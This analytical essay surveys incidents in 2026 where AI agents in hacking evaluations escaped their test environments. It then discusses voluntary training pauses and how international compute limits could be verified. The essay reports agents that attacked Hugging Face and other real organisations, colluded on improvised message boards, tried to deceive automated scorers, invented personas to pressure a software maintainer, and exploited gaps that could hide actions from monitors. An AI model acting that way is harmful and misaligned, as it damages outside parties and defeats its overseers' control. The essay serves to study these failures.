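
- Misconfiguration: people set up the test wrongly, for example by leaving an internet connection open or setting an impossible task.
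- Overreach: the agent pursued its task by means that its instructions ruled out or its operators plainly didn't intend.
- Escape as an end: the agent tried to get out because it had some aim beyond the task, such as avoiding shutdown.

Misconfiguration explains how an agent could reach the outside world, while overreach in pursuit of a task and seeking escape as an end explain why it acted as it did. More than one of these explanations can apply to the same incident, and they call for different remedies. Correct settings would close a particular gap, but an agent prone to overreach would look for another whenever its task was hard. An agent that sought escape as an end would keep looking even when its task was easy.

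### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the break-in worked. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company switched off its usual filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sealed environment to keep the agents off the internet.

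The agents were also supposed to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report published by METR, that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

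Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took no part in the attack, but more than 90% of the 533 already established on the board beforehand joined in. Other agents might have been less willing, because those that found the board had usually been looking for a way to cheat.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They gained administrator-level access to part of the company's systems and copied four private code repositories and some other private data. Hugging Face caught the attack without knowing who was behind it, disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one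 of its models* (2026).

OpenAI began to investigate only on 19 July, after an alert about agents attacking its own research systems. The next day, it found that the agents had the stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying later that the agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI". OpenAI's report says, more narrowly, that the agents gained administrator control of part of its research infrastructure, and that the company found no effect on customer data or its products.

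Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July, but most of the activity had already ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think some outside process probably ended the agents' runs. The attack may therefore have stopped partly by luck.

### Why the agents did it

Many ExploitGym tasks cannot be solved by the required method. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

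The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They could have submitted them and passed, but they wrongly expected the scoring program to read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on another motive, the search for ready-made solutions. In both accounts the agents were trying to pass the test, but fooling the scorer is more worrying because it involves deceiving an overseer. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications that agents made to try out this kind of deception. In every case the investigators saw, the target was the automatic scorer, not a person.

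Overreach is the best-supported explanation. The instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the specified flaw, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. Misconfiguration contributed, because the impossible tasks pushed agents towards cheating, but the agents exploited previously unknown flaws rather than a connection OpenAI had left open. There is little sign that they sought escape for its own sake. When Hugging Face revoked their access, the agents that Wijk and colleagues quote waited or told the others that the access had stopped working. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

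Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances of passing, to gather information for the others. Overreach explains this less well, because an agent that cared only about its own task would not do it. OpenAI suggests that training agents to collaborate through an approved tool led them to collaborate in other ways too.

Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it got hold of the hidden original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. This is a modest form of premise 5, because the agents were only aiming for a high score and didn't need to want freedom for its own sake. The habit persisted after OpenAI repaired the environment. On 6 July, after an earlier break-in, OpenAI replaced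 the software that agents had used to leave messages, which erased the old ones, but by 8 July agents had set up new message boards.

The independent investigation also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They found that the model made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had lied. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from their report. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, so only OpenAI has explained that part. METR thinks a full inquiry should cover training, and The Decoder reports that such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

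### Three companies, then a fourth incident

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests.

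In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. It recognised that the company was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, and then used that company's credentials. An internal research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

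Anthropic initially judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' aims. Misconfiguration was part of the explanation, since Claude never had to break through a barrier. But in September, Anthropic withdrew much of its first judgement. It now thinks the models were reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue.

To test this, the company restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped the attack only when the evidence was unmistakable. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The research model continued the attack in most of its restarts, which suggests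 that its earlier good behaviour was luck. Opus 4.7 did better in that it attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

These experiments are good evidence of overreach, and stronger evidence than the models' own statements that they were in a simulation. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to evade oversight. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate on the real internet could be lower than 30%.

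In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. METR has agreed to investigate all four.

### The UK government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered its incident through an alert about data leaving one of its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

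In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert.

AISI says this was not an escape, because it had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had also not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Misconfiguration played some part, since faulty instructions in some runs led agents to believe the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI attributes the deception to persistent pursuit of the task, a form of overreach. It has not determined whether, or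 when, the agents understood that their targets were real.

### Later cases

OpenAI disclosed two more cases of models escaping tests on the day AISI's incident became public, according to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026). In the next major incident, on 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a limit on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, Press Trust of India reported that month. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused training of its most capable models, its second pause since July, as Parekh's *AI* (2026) notes. A chatbot is a source of answers, which weakly suggests overreach. The behaviour was more serious because it happened during training, which might have reinforced it.

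In October, the research company Trajectory Labs gave agents the deliberately impossible task of obtaining the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The Russian-language article *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (andreyex.ru) describes how about 40 agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the FrontierMath benchmark, for administrators' credentials and private records. When researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised that it was a copy and returned to the live site. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this. The agents overreached, since nobody told them to hack, but their instructions strongly encouraged such behaviour.

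A case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November is harder to classify. Hindustan Times reports that an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI says it is uncertain of the cause, but suspects a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. The scripts served no obvious task, so the case does not fit overreach well, but one plan that was never carried out is very weak evidence that the agent sought escape as an end in itself.

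Other suspicions have even less evidence to support them. In November, a member of the US government repeated a contact's belief that superintelligence might have caused a series of technical outages. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigations pointed instead to ordinary causes, such as a router installation and a software bug.

### How far this supports the containment claim

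Only some of these incidents tested a barrier. AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, and Anthropic's agents found the connection open. OpenAI's agents broke out of an environment that the company had tried to seal, using an internal service that they needed for their work. That service is the kind of useful contact that premise 6 describes. The models were not improving themselves, and the research model was about the same size as one already on sale, so containment failed against systems far weaker than those the argument is about. But OpenAI's barrier was software on connected machines, and none of the incidents tested a computer with no network connection.

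Several failures also lasted a long time before the organisation running the test understood them.

| Incident | Agents first acted outside | Organisation running the test found out | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 July | 19–20 July | An alert about attacks on OpenAI's own systems |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | A search of old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
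| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | Preparing records for METR |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving a test system |

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach about its first three incidents had noticed nothing. Once the testers found out, they acted quickly, and AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert. OpenAI could have acted much sooner. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, yet the tests resumed two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. This was as much a failure of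 oversight as of containment, because people had the evidence but did not understand it.

The incidents are a poor guide to the products customers use because the safeguards were missing. In OpenAI's later experiments, the software and standing instructions from its products made models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym. Anthropic says the filters on one of its released models would have blocked its three main incidents. But developers have to test models without these protections to learn what the models can do, and containment matters most during those tests. Monitoring can't fully replace it. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

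Hugging Face went to the authorities before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. This is hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion of a publicity stunt, which Pinsent Masons mentions. AI companies may still have an interest in how they describe the danger. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. The agents' actions in July do not establish this forecast.

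The incidents also cannot show how often containment holds. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12, while Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one in 23,500. These rates differ by a factor of about 1,900, mostly because they count different behaviour in different tests, and neither measures how often a barrier fails. An organisation that never searches its records will also find no incidents to report. Parekh cites an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, but there is no matching count of the runs in which nothing went wrong.

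This missing rate determines whether a barrier is likely to last for seven systems or 69, as in the earlier calculation. Developers could estimate it by having agents repeatedly attack a test environment and publishing the failures along with the number of attempts. OpenAI now plans regular automated attacks on its own defences, which could supply these figures for today's models, but not for more capable successors.

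## The record of restraint: what happened when developers held back

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training and withheld some models. These decisions are evidence about premise 8, that at least one developer will go ahead even if others hold back. They also show how long restraint lasts when only a company's own judgement enforces it.

### The pause letter of 2023

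On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter. The signatories called on all developers to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the developers would not agree. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. No major developer paused and no government imposed a moratorium. Google was training its Gemini model by May, and Musk launched a competing company, xAI, in July.

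Even so, nobody released a model clearly more powerful than GPT-4 in those six months, because rivals needed longer than that to catch up. The lack of a release is therefore not evidence that the letter worked.

Anthropic's chief executive still thinks that a pause in 2023 made little sense, because developers would have had no good use for the extra months (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Models then could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so experiments on them would have taught researchers little about controlling systems that can. This is a reasonable point about experiments, but governments could have used the time to write laws, and companies to improve their security.

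### A pledge dropped and a model held back

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped the promise in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had in effect accepted the competition claim as a reason not to stop alone. The newsletter Transformer headlined its report "The end of voluntary pauses", which turned out to be premature.

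*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical personal blog Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. The Next Web reports that on 5 June Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown among frontier developers but did not offer to pause alone. Four days later it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous requests.

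Anthropic held a model back for four months just after it had stopped promising to pause. A delayed release protects the public from misuse, but it may not slow self-improvement. The company can keep using the model for its own research, and the speed claim is about that internal use.

### The pauses after the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's first pause did affect training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said it had paused trial-and-feedback training for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days later.

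Anthropic stopped its outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. With such criteria, the length of a pause depends on its results, although here Anthropic both set the criteria and judged whether the teams had met them.

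Both companies also changed how they supervise agents. Fortune (2026) describes an OpenAI system that should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause it automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. These measures could remain in place after training resumed.

OpenAI's September pause was broader, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links the decision to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had overstepped their instructions on American government websites, and adds that the company expects to need more pauses as the technology develops.

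OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then repaired the flaws and tightened its network restrictions. It could have run the same tests without a pause, but its most capable models would meanwhile have been training behind barriers that agents could get through.

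Outsiders did not learn until 23 October, more than three weeks later, that training had resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses during an earlier review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told both organisations it had repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither had verified this.

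On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Cancelling a release is a stronger step than pausing it because a cancellation has no end date, but OpenAI soon released another model in the same line, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had also said in August that it would withdraw its models from Grok Build, a coding tool owned by Musk's company SpaceX, because it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of use. By 2 December, it had reversed that decision and agreed to supply the tool with its GPT-6 models, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. OpenAI says the new contract has stronger protections.

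### The calls to "pace the frontier"

In July 2026, while companies were pausing on their own, more than 1,300 employees signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, with signatories from every American frontier developer. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, note that the signatories asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. These signatories wanted the ability to slow down later, whereas those of 2023 had wanted an immediate halt. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, which did not require either company to stop anything.

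Fist and Khan think the letter depends on three claims: that full automation of AI research is close, that it would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. They consider the timing uncertain but favour preparing anyway, with measures that would do little damage if the danger proved overblown.

Amodei went further in his September essay, writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps: each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to the first. Outside evaluators don't slow research, but they could tell the public whether a company that claims to have slowed down has done so.

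Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this commitment. Musk posted "Dario is right", but the post did not commit xAI to anything. Leaders at Google also agreed with Amodei within a day, according to Connor Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not agree. ETV Bharat reports that he implied the industry didn't need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety and security concerns.

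Anthropic's evaluators had begun work by November. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. If evaluators can't see the most commercially sensitive work, they may miss the research that matters most for self-improvement.

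### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay is meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft, and that no incident prompted it. Anthropic also began to wait 14 days before using any new frontier-advancing model for research on more capable successors, though safety research is exempt. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and plans to move more than 100 others. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

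A six-week delay to one training run slows AI progress by much less than six weeks. Smaller experiments continue in the meantime, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), so the run should start in January with better methods than it would have had in November. Eli Lifland (2026) uses a forecasting model in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

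Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout an intelligence explosion, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait applies to each new frontier model, so its effect accumulates. It would add about 8% to a six-month generation and 23% to a two-month one, so it slows the loop proportionally more as the loop gets faster. These forecasts depend on a model of an explosion that nobody has observed, but the comparison between the two measures is probably more reliable than either number.

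The Tech Trenches post questions how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, since only the company knew the original date. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something. The company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and be using its computers for the next stage of training. The prospectus doesn't rule this out, because a company can postpone a run for several reasons at once.

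### What rivals released in the meantime

In the table below, the August and September dates come from reports by Hindustan Times, 9to5Mac, Bloomberg, AFP, Reuters and 9to5Google. Tech Trenches gives the dates of Anthropic's November releases. Google's later releases appear in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals.

| Month in 2026 | What developers held back | What developers released or announced |
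|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI: some training for two weeks, and its largest run until the 28th. Anthropic: some riskier training for several weeks | Meta's Muse Glimmer (10th), xAI's Grok 4.6 (12th), a DeepSeek test model (21st) |
| September | OpenAI: training of its most capable models, from the 20th | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (1st), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (3rd), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (22nd), Google's Gemini 4 Argon (30th) |
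| October | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The first general releases of Google's Gemini 4 models (from mid-month) |
| November | Anthropic: pretraining of its next model, and general release of some newer models | Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9th), Google's Gemini 4 Neon (18th) |

Rivals did not stop when one company paused, and the companies that paused kept releasing products. But the dates don't show that anyone took advantage of a pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI stopped training, so it must have trained the model well before OpenAI stopped. Since large training runs take months, a rival that sped up in response to the September pause might not have a new model ready until the following year.

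### Why developers continue

Martin thinks the companies are in a kind of Prisoner's Dilemma, in which none wants to slow down without assurance that the others won't exploit it. OpenAI made a similar complaint on 30 November. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

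Investors add to the pressure. AI shares fell in the week after Amodei's September essay, and Martin notes that both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public. In November, by contrast, Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after they began trading. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the decision. Investors may also have thought a six-week delay hardly mattered.

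In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons for not stopping altogether. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are very large, and he believes that careful developers can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could be built safely. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out that he was wrong. Amodei also doesn't say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every developer in the world joined it. Their joining would remove his first reason but leave the other two.

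Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from competition with China. He wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious about an agreement, and to resume only if negotiations fail. He and Amodei also disagree about how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that making it very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead would last. Pauses of a few weeks cannot resolve either disagreement.

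Jeff Clune is a computer scientist who co-founded a company called Recursive Superintelligence. He writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should be among those who build it. He also expects enormous benefits, such as cures for all diseases, and thinks the same methods can make AI safer by automatically finding and repairing a model's faults.

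Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, its date is not fixed, and a delay would be valuable if safety researchers used it well. A new company also adds a developer that might go ahead. In the earlier example of five developers, a sixth would raise from 41% to 47% the chance that at least one builds a dangerous system. Clune's decision reduces the risk only if his company makes the others safer or replaces a more careless one. His methods for finding faults might make other developers safer if they adopt them.

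### Who else could go ahead

Google is the most obvious candidate to continue alone, since it has the money, staff and chips to do so. Freedom Bunker reports that one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

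Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the leaders. If the leader stopped completely for six weeks while open-weight developers kept their pace, the gap would shrink to about two and a half months. An 11-day stop would close less than a tenth of the four-month gap. Once somebody publishes a dangerous model's parameters, developers cannot withdraw the copies by pausing later.

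This estimate may understate the gap, because companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, as Fist and Khan point out. Trailing developers might also slow down if the leader did. Some train their models on the answers of more capable ones, a method called distillation, and would have less to learn from if the leaders stopped releasing new models. The four-month lag therefore makes premise 7 plausible for leaders that keep advancing, but it does not show how soon others would overtake a leader that stopped.

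### Two cases from biology

The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research lasted about seven months, far longer than OpenAI's pauses. Scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from cancer-causing animal viruses. No researchers are known to have broken the moratorium before the Asilomar conference replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments.

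Several conditions made the biologists' pause easier than a pause in AI would be. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and most depended on public funders, who could later insist on the new rules. The biologists postponed experiments they could describe precisely, and they had a conference coming to decide what would follow. AI companies depend on investors and customers, and they can't easily separate dangerous research from the rest because the same agents and computers serve both. They would also have to worry that a rival's AI could help design a more capable successor during the pause, a risk the biologists did not face with bacteria.

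The norm against editing the genes of future children did not hold. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had started such a pregnancy to try to make twin girls resistant to HIV. He had worked largely in secret, so most of his colleagues learned of the experiment only after the twins were born. A Chinese court sent him to prison the following year.

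One person, He Jiankui, was enough to break the norm, as the competition claim would predict. But the direct harm was limited to the children and their families, and other scientists condemned him rather than rushing to copy him. They had little to gain by following him, whereas an AI developer that ignores a pause can gain customers and better tools for its next round of research. The case supports premise 8 but not premise 9, because one defector did not cause a disaster that others could not repair. A court could also punish He afterwards, but punishing an AI developer would help little if nobody could switch off its system.

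### What nobody can observe

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed in 2026 without the pauses. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September may or may not have prevented another attack. Even if the pause set OpenAI back, it may not have slowed the field, because customers could switch to a rival. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025, a period that includes the summer when Anthropic paused some of its training. That pause was clearly too small to reverse the trend, but the estimate can't show whether progress would have been faster without it.

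The record shows that voluntary restraint is possible despite competition. Two leading companies stopped work they wanted to do, and OpenAI, at least, repaired faults that it might otherwise have left in place. The argument about competition, however, concerns a leader that stops long enough for others to catch up, and no leader did. Every pause was shorter than the estimated four-month gap to open-weight models. It remains unknown whether rivals would overtake a leader that stopped for long enough, or would slow down without its work to follow.

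Companies could make the next pause more informative by publishing the planned dates of training runs and the conditions for resuming work in advance. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has decided to publish a measure of its progress based on how well its models predict text. If the measure levelled off during a pause and then rose unusually fast, the pause would mostly have delayed the company's progress by a few weeks before it caught up.

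## Agreements to bind every developer, and whether they could be checked

A voluntary pause binds only the company that makes it. To answer the competition claim, an agreement would have to cover every developer able to build a dangerous system, define what they may not do, allow breaches to be detected in time to stop them, and ensure that developers lose more than they gain by breaking the rules.

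An agreement that covers every developer must also involve governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that every state with large numbers of AI chips would have to take part, because it could misuse the chips itself or rent them out. The Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that coordination among democracies, the second step of Amodei's plan, cannot contain risks on the scale he describes. It proposes a United Nations process on verification.

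The penalty needed to deter a breach depends on the chance of getting caught. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, an inescapable penalty only had to exceed a quarter of the benefit of RSI. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed half of the benefit. If they catch one in ten, it has to exceed two and a half times the benefit, and a company may not have that much to lose.

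### How better algorithms erode a limit

Most proposals limit the computation in a training run, counted in basic arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit what the finished system can do, but they count operations because these are easier to define and measure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposals for outright bans with thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so the strictest ban would forbid a training run the size of GPT-4's, while the loosest would allow one about fifty times as large.

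If a dangerous system takes 10^27 operations to train and an agreement caps training at 10^26, the cap has a tenfold margin. That margin shrinks as developers find methods that need less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of k each year, the margin lasts log(10)/log(k) years.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the requirement halves about every eight months, or falls roughly 3-fold a year, so the margin would last about 2.1 years. Its 95% interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, which would make the margin last between 1.4 and 3.9 years. Chan and colleagues' growth example uses a more recent halving time of 4.5 months. At that rate, the requirement would fall about 6-fold a year and the margin would last 1.3 years. The 4.5-month figure is uncertain too, since published estimates of efficiency progress differ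 by a factor of ten. If automated research cut the halving time to three months, the requirement would fall 16-fold a year and the margin would last ten months. A three-month halving time is hypothetical, but progress in the growth example with r at 1.39 is faster than that by the third doubling.

In that example, a regulator who cut the cap tenfold each time the margin ran out would have to make the first cut after about 11 months, the second four and a half months later, and the third less than two months after that. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms, and to let the agreement's technical staff help adjust the thresholds. Research on algorithms is harder to police than large training runs because many experiments need only a few chips.

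A cap on training also leaves out much of what drives RSI. A company that stayed under the cap could still run millions of copies of an existing model as researchers, unless the agreement limited that too.

### Checking the computers that developers declare

Under the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, companies would first confidentially report their large clusters of AI chips and what they used them for. Inspectors would then have to establish that the declared work took place, that it obeyed the rules, that the same computers did no undeclared work, and that nobody had hidden other computers. A violator will exploit the weakest check. If inspectors catch 90% of breaches on declared computers but find only 20% of hidden ones, a violator will hide its computers, and inspectors will catch about 20% of breaches.

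Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating a randomly chosen part of it on a computer that both sides trust and comparing the results. They could also compare the declared work with the electricity the cluster used. The table summarises six verification methods that Baker and colleagues consider largely independent of one another.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Readiness |
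|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | What each chip ran | Tampering by a manufacturer or a skilled hacker | Some versions on sale, but probably not secure enough |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Work that differs from the declaration | Disguised work, until analysis improves | Needs development; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors, with repeat calculations | More computation than the company declared | Small runs within the margin of error | Needs development |
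| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | A small or loyal team | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | People who lie well | Could start soon |
| Intelligence agencies | Any kind of breach | Well-kept secrets | In use for other purposes |

Even a small error in measuring computation could hide a large violation. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If meters can measure a year's work only to within 5%, the company could hide 6 × 10^25 operations, six times a limit of 10^25.

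Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but automated research could weaken them. If 200 people know about a breach and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one of them will. If AI agents do most of the work and only 20 people know, the chance falls to 18%.

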